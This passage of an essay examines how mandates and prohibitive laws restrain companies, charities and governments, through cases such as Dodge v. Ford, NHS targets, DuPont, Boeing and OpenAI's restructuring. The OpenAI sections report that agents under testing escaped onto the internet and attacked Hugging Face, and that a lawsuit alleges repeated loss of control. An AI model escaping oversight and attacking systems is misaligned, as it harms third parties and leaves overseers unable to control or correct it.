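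The decision therefore bars directors from openly treating shareholders' returns as secondary, but it doesn't require them to choose the most profitable option every time. The court let Ford go ahead with his expansion, and he could probably have defended the lower prices too by saying they would pay off in the long run.

Kuipers cites a more recent case, decided in 2010, in which eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified advertising site Craigslist, sued the site's founders. The founders had adopted a takeover defence to protect the site's culture, which put serving users ahead of making money. A Delaware judge struck the defence down because, by choosing to operate as a for-profit company, they had accepted a duty to promote its value for stockholders.

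Ford and the Craigslist founders both hurt their cases by being frank about their motives. Directors who justified the same plans as a way to build customer loyalty might well have won. The duty to shareholders seems to affect how directors explain their decisions more than which decisions they make, at least when nobody is trying to buy the company.

### Benefit corporations

A newer kind of company makes such explanations unnecessary. In 2010 Maryland became the first state to recognise the benefit corporation, after lobbying by a nonprofit called B Lab, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. Delaware later adopted its own version, the public benefit corporation. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit, a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. Unlike a nonprofit,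 it can still pay its profits to shareholders.

This gives directors more freedom but little more obligation. Suppose a bakery's charter states that its purpose is to employ former prisoners. Its directors could justify ending the hiring programme by citing the shareholders' interests, or keeping it at a loss by citing the charter, and either decision would be hard to challenge. In Delaware, the former prisoners can't sue over how the directors balance these interests, because only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally 2% of the company, can do so.

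### Charitable purposes

Charities still face stricter limits on their purposes than companies do. Every purpose of an English charity must fall under a heading in the Charities Act 2011, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, and must benefit the public. American tax law has similar categories and forbids charities from paying their profits to insiders.

Public authorities usually enforce these limits, the Charity Commission in England and the state attorneys general in the United States. The people a charity benefits may be in no position to sue it. A charity that funds research into heart disease, for example, may mainly benefit people who are not yet ill. Donors can rarely enforce a charity's purpose once they have given the money. Attorneys general also have many other responsibilities. In 2016, researchers at the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted the equivalent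 of about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across all the states' offices.

An organization can also outlast its original purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and it became known by the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. It paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, which a large trial found effective in 1955. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957. In 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects, and it now works on the health of mothers and babies.

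Under the old kind of charter, the charity would have closed, like the bridge company. Closing would have lost a national network of volunteers and considerable fundraising skill, so the change was easy to justify. An organisation that cared only about its own survival would have made the same choice and given the same reasons. Other charities have closed, including Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States and shut down within a year of winning at the Supreme Court in 2015. In both cases, the mandate did not determine the outcome, because the people in charge were free to decide whether to continue.

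A charity's assets are harder to move to a new purpose than the charity itself. When a charity can no longer use its assets for their original purpose, a court can redirect them to a similar one under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". The court cannot give them to private owners. This principle was central to the dispute over OpenAI, where the charitable assets included control of one of the world's most valuable companies.

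### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit arm to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation. Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* explains that the nonprofit would have given up absolute control of the business in return for shares. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, objected.

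The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had the power to oppose the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. That October both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object to a revised plan.

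California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main ones:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and can't change it without the nonprofit's written approval.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
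- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or control.

These terms are much stronger than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation. On safety, they require directors to consider a single interest instead of balancing several, which is easier to check. The special shares also prevent new share issues from diluting the nonprofit's control, a problem raised in Engadget's article. OpenAI can sell as many ordinary shares as it likes without affecting the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

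But the conditions depend heavily on the Foundation's board. It may give up the special shares, and the 21 days' notice warns California without giving it the power to block. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. The agreement required only two who don't, including the chair of the safety committee. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI met this requirement in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. That left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original plan, adds that the Foundation is not alone in having the right to dismiss the company's directors.

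### The OpenAI agreement after a year

Musk asked a federal court to undo the restructuring. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury ruled only on the time limits, not on the allegation that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. So far no court has decided whether the restructuring was faithful to the mission, and the bargain with the attorneys general is the main check on it.

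The commercial pressure has since grown. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). The Foundation is now the country's largest charity, according to a December New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A rise in the company's value gives the Foundation more to spend on its mission, but also a financial reason to want the company to grow.

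A more serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The safety committee's most specific power is to halt a release, which was little help because the agents ran on experimental models. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, so its mandate covered the problem, but only in general terms.

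Both attorneys general have since investigated. Delaware served OpenAI with a subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Two weeks later California sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

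California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state could bring both claims against a business with no charitable mission. Perhaps its lawyers thought it easier to prove that OpenAI had endangered or misled people than that it had failed to benefit humanity. OpenAI's mission is so broad that a court has very little to measure conduct against, and most of the force of the 2025 agreement comes from its narrower terms about who appoints whom and who can stop what.

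### A central bank with one target

A legislature can tell an organisation what to achieve instead of listing what it may do. New Zealand did this with its central bank in 1989. Inflation had been above 10% for much of the 1970s and 1980s, and the bank's previous mandate had covered production, trade and employment as well as stable prices. The new law made stable prices the bank's main job.

The finance minister and the bank's governor had to agree on a target and publish it. The first target was inflation between 0 and 2%. The bank could then set policy without instructions from ministers, but it had to report regularly, and the government could dismiss a governor who performed badly. Ministers could override the target only through a formal public order. The law therefore restrained the government as well as the bank, since a minister could no longer quietly ask for low interest rates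 before an election.

By 1992 inflation was down to about 1%, and many other countries adopted similar targets. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2003), Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan questioned whether these written mandates were responsible for lower inflation. They compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also been higher there to begin with. Once they adjusted for that difference, the advantage largely disappeared.

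Suppose inflation everywhere is returning towards 2%, and each country closes four-fifths of the gap. A country that starts at 12% ends at 4%, a fall of 8 points. One that starts at 4% ends at 2.4%, a fall of 1.6 points. If the first country had adopted an inflation target, the target would seem to have worked very well even though it did nothing.

Twenty countries are a small sample, and some of those without a formal target, such as the United States, had central banks that were determined to keep inflation low anyway. Targets might also have been how the high-inflation countries caught up. The study therefore does more to show that the fall in inflation doesn't prove targets work than to show that targets are ineffective. Even if it doesn't lower inflation, a target can be worth having because it lets the public see what the bank is trying to do and whether it has succeeded.

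New Zealand's target was also unusually hard to cheat. The national statistics agency measures inflation, so the bank can't improve the figure by changing its own records. The bank could still neglect goals outside the target. Unemployment rose above 10% in the early 1990s, though the bank was only one of several causes. A later government added employment to the bank's mandate in 2018, and its successor removed it in 2023.

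### Measured and unmeasured work

Most organisations have several jobs to do, and only some are easy to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for those jobs can draw effort away from the rest, and that a flat salary is sometimes better.

Suppose a nurse divides ten hours between dressing wounds, which her manager counts, and listening to patients, which nobody counts. Neither task can fully replace the other, so we can model the value of her work as the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each.

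| Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If a target moves her from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1, the measured output, which is all her manager sees, rises by 80% while the value of her work falls by 40%. If she moves just one hour, the value falls by only 2%, so a mild incentive does little damage. If she had already been neglecting wounds, at 1 and 9, a target that brought her to 5 and 5 would raise the value of her work by two-thirds. Whether a target helps depends on how badly the organisation was neglecting the measured task and on how strong the incentive is.

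### Targets in English hospitals

In the early 2000s, England's National Health Service (NHS) put hospitals under heavy pressure to meet targets. From 2001 the government gave each NHS hospital trust between zero and three stars, depending mainly on whether it met a few key targets, and published the results. Managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood called the system a regime of "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

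The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in 2004. But Bevan and Hood found a good deal of gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside the limit and very few just outside it. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances because the four-hour clock started only when the patients came through the door.

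In the worst case they describe, Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients without falsifying records, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years as a result. This is the nurse's problem on a larger scale, and the hospital's official figures would have shown only that new patients were waiting less.

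Other evidence suggests that much of the improvement was real. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the same regime. It found that the targets cut long waits for planned treatment, and it found no sign that hospitals did less of their unmeasured work or that patients left in worse health. Long waits had been a common complaint about the NHS for years, so hospitals may have started nearer to 1 and 9 than to 5 and 5. An average can also hide something as serious as what happened in Bristol.

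Bevan and Hood suggested that governments could keep targets but make it harder for managers to predict exactly what would count, and send people to check hospitals in person. A manager who doesn't know whether this year's rating will include follow-up appointments has a reason to keep them running. But an unpredictable rating seems unfair to managers, who may lose their jobs over something nobody told them to improve.

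### Incomplete contracts

Both kinds of mandate have gaps. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what each party should do in every situation. Gaps remain because nobody can foresee every situation, describing the foreseeable ones takes time, and some duties can't be enforced because no court could tell whether anyone had performed them.

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compare giving an AI system a reward to maximise with writing an employment contract. If a robot's reward depends only on how fast it carries boxes across a room, it may knock over a vase in its way. A human worker would walk round the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it. She knows that her employer would object and her colleagues would think badly of her,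 and a court would probably read a duty of reasonable care into the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to learn and apply these background norms, because even better-written rewards will always leave something out.

This argument also explains why very short mandates have often worked tolerably well. A charity's governing document can simply say "relieve poverty" because trustees, staff and judges already share a rough idea of what that includes. But a shared understanding of the purpose doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. Managers at English hospitals knew that leaving a sick person in an ambulance defeated the purpose of the four-hour target, and some did it anyway because their jobs depended on meeting it.

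Another way to deal with gaps is to settle in advance who decides matters the contract does not cover. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership consists largely of this right, since an owner controls whatever the contract has not assigned to someone else. The OpenAI agreement also assigns such rights. The nonprofit's board settles disagreements over what help the company owes the nonprofit, and the safety committee can stop a release because of a danger that no written threshold covers. But people can use these rights only if they know a decision is needed. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

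## How prohibitive laws work

California's claims against OpenAI rest on prohibitive laws, which apply to any business regardless of its mission. Lawmakers don't have to decide what a steel company should achieve before they forbid it to fix prices, and the company can still do anything they haven't banned. This makes a prohibition easier to write than a mandate. But someone still has to foresee the harm, prove who caused it and impose a penalty that the organisation would rather avoid. Proof is difficult because most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and it is not obvious that a company has one.

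### Borrowing an employee's intent

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that a corporation could not commit a felony, although its members could. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railway had published a rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit, usually 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to refund five cents per hundred pounds so that the buyer would not send the sugar by water. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such refunds a crime and treated an employee's act as the company's own. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railway $108,000.

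The railway argued that the fine would fall on innocent shareholders, and that the company could not have committed a crime because no board has the power to authorise one. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a company can fairly be held responsible for what its agents knew and intended, since it profits from their work and can act only through them. The justices added that the ban on refunds had failed while only individuals faced punishment, because the railways kept the benefit. Later in 1909, the Court also ruled that a company could be fined even though the same law prescribed prison, which no company can serve.

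One way to hold a company guilty of a crime is to attribute an employee's intent to it, which avoids the question of whether the company itself has a mind. Under this rule, one dishonest clerk can make a company of 100,000 people guilty if he was doing his job and meant to benefit the company. British law traditionally required a senior person to be guilty, which is why the prosecution over the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster collapsed.

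Hasnas argues in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz* (2010) that the 1909 decision that established the American rule was a serious mistake, because punishing one party for another's crime conflicts with the ethical principles behind criminal law. This objection is reasonable when applied to employees who knew nothing, but weaker when applied to shareholders, who would have kept the profits if nobody had discovered the crime. A government could also take those profits through civil penalties, without a criminal conviction.

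### Knowledge that no single employee had

Sometimes no employee knew enough to be guilty. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from a branch of the Bank of New England. Each time he handed one teller several cheques together, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not report these withdrawals to the government, although banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000.

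The trial judge told the jury to add together everything the bank's employees knew through their work. If one employee knew part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank counted as knowing all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, but McDonough and two head tellers went free.

The bank appealed, arguing that the instruction would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeal judge, Bownes (1987), upheld the conviction in *United States v. Bank of New England*. He reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among departments and should not be able to plead innocence on the grounds that nobody had combined it. Without such a rule, a company could protect itself by keeping its employees ignorant of one another's work.

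To convict the bank, prosecutors had to do more than add up what its employees knew. They also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, either through an employee who deliberately failed to report or through "flagrant organizational indifference". To judge indifference, the jury could consider how the bank trained its staff, checked on them and carried out its policies. This test comes closer to treating the organisation as an agent in List and Pettit's sense, because it depends on procedures rather than any one person's thoughts.

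The case is still poor evidence that courts will convict when nobody understood what was happening. A teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker avoiding the rule. General Motors before 2007 would be a harder case, because its engineers knew the separate facts about the switch and the airbags but apparently had no comparable suspicion.

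### Punishing the people in charge

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, but a director sentenced to prison must serve the sentence personally. Prosecutors can therefore charge officers as well as the company, or instead of it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors needed to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. American law reserves this strict liability mainly for areas such as food and medicine, where violations can endanger the public. A long prison sentence would seem unjust under this rule, because the person convicted may have intended nothing wrong.

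For most other crimes, prosecutors must prove the officer's own intent, which is difficult when many people contributed to a decision. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, prosecutors charged one employee, a technical pilot who had dealt with the regulator. A jury acquitted him in 2022. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), his main defence was that he was a scapegoat for failures of Boeing's corporate culture.

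Boeing's leaders have also avoided liability for a later accident, in which part of a 737 MAX's fuselage blew out in flight in January 2024. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that a Delaware court dismissed a civil suit over the blowout against current and former directors and officers. Boeing might have faced no penalty for the crashes if the law punished only individuals, while punishing only companies would let managers treat fines as a business expense. In the 1909 case, the court avoided both problems by fining the railway and its manager together.

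### Becker's condition and the deterrence trap

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare the expected penalty for a crime with the gain. If *p* is the probability of detection and punishment, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain, a penalty deters when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. The factory that found polluting cheaper than stopping was making this calculation.

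Suppose a crime would bring a company $100 million and the authorities catch one such crime in ten. The fine must then exceed $1 billion to deter the company. But if the company is worth $600 million, it can lose only $600 million, however large the fine.

| Probability of detection | Fine needed to deter | Expected loss if the fine takes the whole company | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over $1 billion | $60 million | No |
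| 15% | Over $667 million | $90 million | No |
| 20% | Over $500 million | $120 million | Yes |

The law professor John Coffee called this the deterrence trap in 1981. In this example, no fine can deter unless the probability of detection is above one in six, which is the gain divided by the company's value. Doubling the maximum fine from $1 billion to $2 billion achieves nothing here. A company can also lower that probability by concealing what it does, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software.

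One remedy is to raise the chance of detection by rewarding those who report violations. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. In price-fixing cases, American prosecutors decline to prosecute the first company to confess, so each member of a cartel worries that another will confess first. Prosecuting individuals also helps, because the threat of prison does not depend on what the company can pay.

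Coffee proposed an equity fine, which a company pays in new shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares might issue 25 million more to a fund for victims, which would then own 20% of the company. This lets a court take some of the value of future profits without draining the cash that pays wages, and it reduces the value of managers' own shares. But an equity fine can't take more than the whole company either. If the company worth $600 million could raise only $200 million in cash, an equity fine would allow a larger penalty. At a 10% chance of detection, though, the fine needed to deter the company would still exceed its value.

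### Companies that can't pay

Limited liability makes the trap worse. A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiaries' debts, so a large group can put its dirtiest factory into a subsidiary with few assets. If the factory contaminates a town, the subsidiary goes bankrupt and the rest of the group keeps its money.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) tested whether protecting parent companies from liability for their subsidiaries' pollution changes how much the subsidiaries pollute. Some American appeals courts had been more willing than others to make parents pay to clean up their subsidiaries' contaminated sites. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court overruled the stricter courts, which gave some parents more protection and left the protection of others roughly unchanged. Akey and Appel compared the two groups before and after the ruling and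 found that stronger protection increased subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9%.

The subsidiaries seem to have polluted more because they spent less on reducing pollution, not because they produced more goods. Akey and Appel also found that the less solvent subsidiaries accounted for the increase, as the deterrence trap predicts. The emissions figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, where factories can estimate their own releases. Errors in those estimates would bias the result only if they changed differently in the two groups after 1998. The result supports making parent companies liable, or requiring companies to insure against the damage they might do, because either would increase the money a court could collect.

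### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont polluted even though it was large enough to pay a huge penalty. From 1951 to 2013, it released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, into the air, the ground and nearby drinking water. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents revealed by lawsuits to reconstruct what DuPont's managers knew.

By 1984 the company's executives knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year they learned that it had entered local water supplies. At a meeting at headquarters, they considered giving up PFOA or reducing the pollution while continuing to use it, but chose to do neither and then doubled production. They were aware of the legal danger, since insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue".

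Shapira and Zingales calculated the value of each option as it would have looked at the time. DuPont began paying significant sanctions only 33 years later, so they treat a $1 billion sanction in 2017 as equivalent to $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of about 7% a year. With a discount rate *r* and a delay of *t* years, Becker's condition becomes *p* × *F* ÷ (1 + *r*)*ᵗ* > *G*, so delaying a fine for many years has the same effect as making it much smaller.

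On these figures, polluting without any abatement was more profitable if executives put the chance of punishment below 19%. This suggests that abatement would have cost roughly $19 million in 1984 money. If the same $1 billion had been due immediately, a chance of about 2% would have been enough to make abatement worthwhile.

Nobody can know how likely the executives thought punishment was. Shapira and Zingales think the probability they had in mind was probably below 19%, because DuPont faced punishment only after several unlikely events. They studied only DuPont, which they chose partly because its good reputation and long-term outlook made it an unlikely offender. The case therefore shows that pollution can be profitable even for a respected company, but not how often it is.

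DuPont also had no simple ban to break. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which the company helped to shape, exempted chemicals already in use from the checks on new ones. Regulators relied on manufacturers to report evidence that their own products were harmful, which gave manufacturers a reason not to look for it. DuPont also hired former regulators. By the time newspapers reported the story, the managers of the 1980s had died or retired, or were not named in the coverage.

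Larger penalties alone might have made this worse by giving the company more reason to hide what it knew. Shapira and Zingales would rather let insiders sue polluters on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. They would also have courts charge interest on damages from the date of the harm, at the company's own discount rate, so that delay would no longer make pollution cheaper.

### Evidence on punishment in general

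In *What Works?* (2016), the criminologist Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed the quantitative studies of corporate crime deterrence. They found little consistent evidence that new laws or punishments work well by themselves. Combinations of measures, such as regular inspections, penalties and advice on how to comply, had the clearest effect.

This fits Becker's condition, since a severe penalty does little without inspectors to find the offence. But it is hard to tell which part of a combination caused the effect, as it was with the Gujarat audit reforms. The studies also mostly count discovered offences, so if a regulator doubles its inspections and the true number of offences falls by a quarter, the recorded number could still rise by half.

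### Arthur Andersen

Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. As regulators began to investigate Enron, Andersen's staff shredded large quantities of documents. Prosecutors charged the firm itself with obstructing justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June.

The fine was $500,000, trivial for a firm with annual revenue of about $9 billion. But clients had begun leaving as soon as prosecutors announced the charge, and a convicted firm could not continue auditing listed companies. Andersen gave up that work in August. It had employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had not told jurors they could convict only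 if they found that the staff knew they were doing wrong.

The *F* in Becker's formula must therefore include everything a company loses, and most of Andersen's loss did not come from the court. The case made many prosecutors wary of charging companies. But Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) found no listed company that failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. Andersen was unusually fragile because its business depended mainly on its reputation and its clients could move to four rivals. A conviction does less damage to a mining company, for example, because its customers care less about its criminal record.

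### Boeing

Prosecutors can avoid repeating what happened to Andersen by using a deferred prosecution agreement. They file a charge but suspend it while the company pays, admits the facts and promises to reform, and they drop it if the company keeps its promises. General Motors obtained such a deal over the ignition switch. Boeing's case shows what can happen when a company breaks its promises.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, alleging that two of its employees misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about changes to a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. Reason's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by the families' lawyer Paul Cassell, argues that if the employees had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes.

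| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charge Boeing and agree to suspend the case for three years |
| January 2024 | Two days before the agreement expires, part of the fuselage blows out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX |
| May 2024 | The Justice Department concludes that Boeing broke the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper anti-fraud programme |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
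| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea deal, partly because Boeing could veto the government's choice of monitor |
| May 2025 | Under a new administration, the department agrees not to prosecute |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge |
| March 2026 | A federal appeals court denies the families' petitions |
| May 2026 | The court refuses to rehear the case |

The 2025 agreement cost Boeing about $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes. The spending on programmes is hardly a penalty, since a careful manufacturer might have spent the money anyway. The families' share is almost $1.3 million for each person who died. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reports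 that payments are about to start and that a separate fund from the 2021 agreement contained $500 million.

O'Connor dismissed the charge but criticised the deal at length. The government had earlier insisted that only an independent monitor could correct Boeing's culture, but now accepted a consultant chosen by Boeing. Prosecutors said a jury might acquit the company, but O'Connor called that claim "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. The pilot's acquittal did not help the prosecutors' argument, since he had blamed the company. O'Connor still held that he could not refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest.

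The families were divided. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families actively supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it. A guaranteed payment now may matter more to a bereaved family than a conviction after years of appeals. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three judges ruled that the Justice Department had consulted the families adequately and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. They also read the agreement as letting prosecutors revive the charge if Boeing breaks it. The court refused to rehear the case on 26 May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

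Many people suspect that some firms are too important to convict. Boeing, for example, is a major military supplier and one of two dominant makers of large airliners, and a conviction can lead the government to stop buying from a company. Eric Holder, then attorney general, told the Senate in 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because doing so might damage the economy.

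The Boeing record only partly supports this suspicion. Prosecutors were ready to accept a guilty plea in 2024, which would have meant a conviction, but the judge rejected the deal. When they later dropped the charge, they cited the risk of losing at trial, not Boeing's importance. But Boeing had broken one agreement and still got a second that required no guilty plea and no independent monitor. Managers at other companies could reasonably conclude that a large company's promises to prosecutors are negotiable.

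Boeing's main punishment was probably the grounding of the 737 MAX for about 20 months, which cost the company many times more than the criminal fines. Regulators can withhold permission to fly without first proving a crime, and they can restore it once the aircraft is safe.

### Breaking up a company

A fine takes some of a company's money but leaves its power intact. Competition law allows courts to reduce that power. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies to monopolise a trade, and in 1911 the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold the division of Standard Oil into 34 companies. Breaking up a monopoly also makes enforcement easier, because regulators no longer have to detect each abuse of its power. The Standard Oil break-up failed as a punishment, however, because John D. Rockefeller held shares in all the new companies and became richer when their price rose.

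Competition law depends on treating a company as one actor. Two sales managers at the same firm can legally agree on a price, but the same agreement between managers at rival firms is a crime. Rivals could make their price-fixing legal by merging, so the law also forbids mergers that would substantially reduce competition.

Courts now seldom break up existing companies. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 under a settlement. But an appeals court overturned an order to split Microsoft in 2001, and in September 2025 a judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, even though he had found that it illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Judges have some reason for caution, because they can't easily reverse a break-up that makes a useful product worse.

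### Prohibitions on charities

Fining a charity takes money from the people it exists to help. The American ban on private gain used to do the same, because the tax authorities enforced it mainly by withdrawing the charity's tax exemption. Since 1996 they have also been able to tax the person who benefited. If a charity pays its director $100,000 more than the job is worth, she owes a tax of $25,000 and has to return the excess. If she keeps the excess, she owes another $200,000.

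American charities also may not support or oppose candidates for public office, a rule that dates from 1954. They may argue for policies and do limited lobbying. The usual reason given for the ban is that donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income, so other taxpayers would be helping to pay for the campaign. The Internal Revenue Service has rarely enforced the ban, but it revoked one church's tax exemption after the church bought newspaper advertisements against Bill Clinton in 1992. In July 2025 the agency told a court that the ban does not cover a church speaking about candidates to its own congregation during services.

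A state attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a charity for the most serious misconduct. New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation in 2018, alleging that it had served Trump's business and political interests. The foundation agreed to dissolve under court supervision. In 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million for breaching his duties to it, including by letting his presidential campaign control a fundraiser for veterans. Other charities received that money and the foundation's remaining assets of about $1.8 million. The foundation had no employees, and its board had not met for years, so closing it harmed almost nobody.

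In 2020 the attorney general also tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies for gun rights and claimed about five million members. She accused its leaders of spending its money on private flights, holidays and favours for friends. In 2022 a judge rejected her request to dissolve the NRA but let the rest of the case continue. He reasoned that the alleged wrongs had mainly hurt the NRA itself, its members and its donors, and that dissolving it could interfere with the members' freedom of speech and assembly. In 2024 a jury ordered Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA for three decades, to repay it about $4.4 million. The judge later barred him from any paid post there for ten years. The NRA continued to operate under new leaders.

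## How governments are restrained when they make the law

When New York's attorney general tried to dissolve the NRA, both sides accepted that a judge would decide. A national government is harder to hold to a judge's decision, because it usually helps to choose the judges, commands the police who would enforce a ruling and, unlike a company, can often change the law. In 1964, for example, the House of Lords held that the British government owed compensation to Burmah Oil, whose installations British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army. Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which retrospectively abolished the right to such compensation.

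### Whether governments are more dangerous than firms

Governments have deliberately killed far more people than companies have. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding battle deaths. His total includes the Holocaust, Stalin's labour camps and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Many scholars think some of his figures are much too high, but even half his total would exceed any plausible count of deliberate killings by companies.

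Counting only deliberate killings favours companies, because most of the harm they do is a side effect of selling things. The World Health Organization has estimated that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century, although some of the sellers were state monopolies. Companies may also look safer because governments don't let them keep armies or nuclear weapons. The East India Company had an army and used it to conquer much of India.

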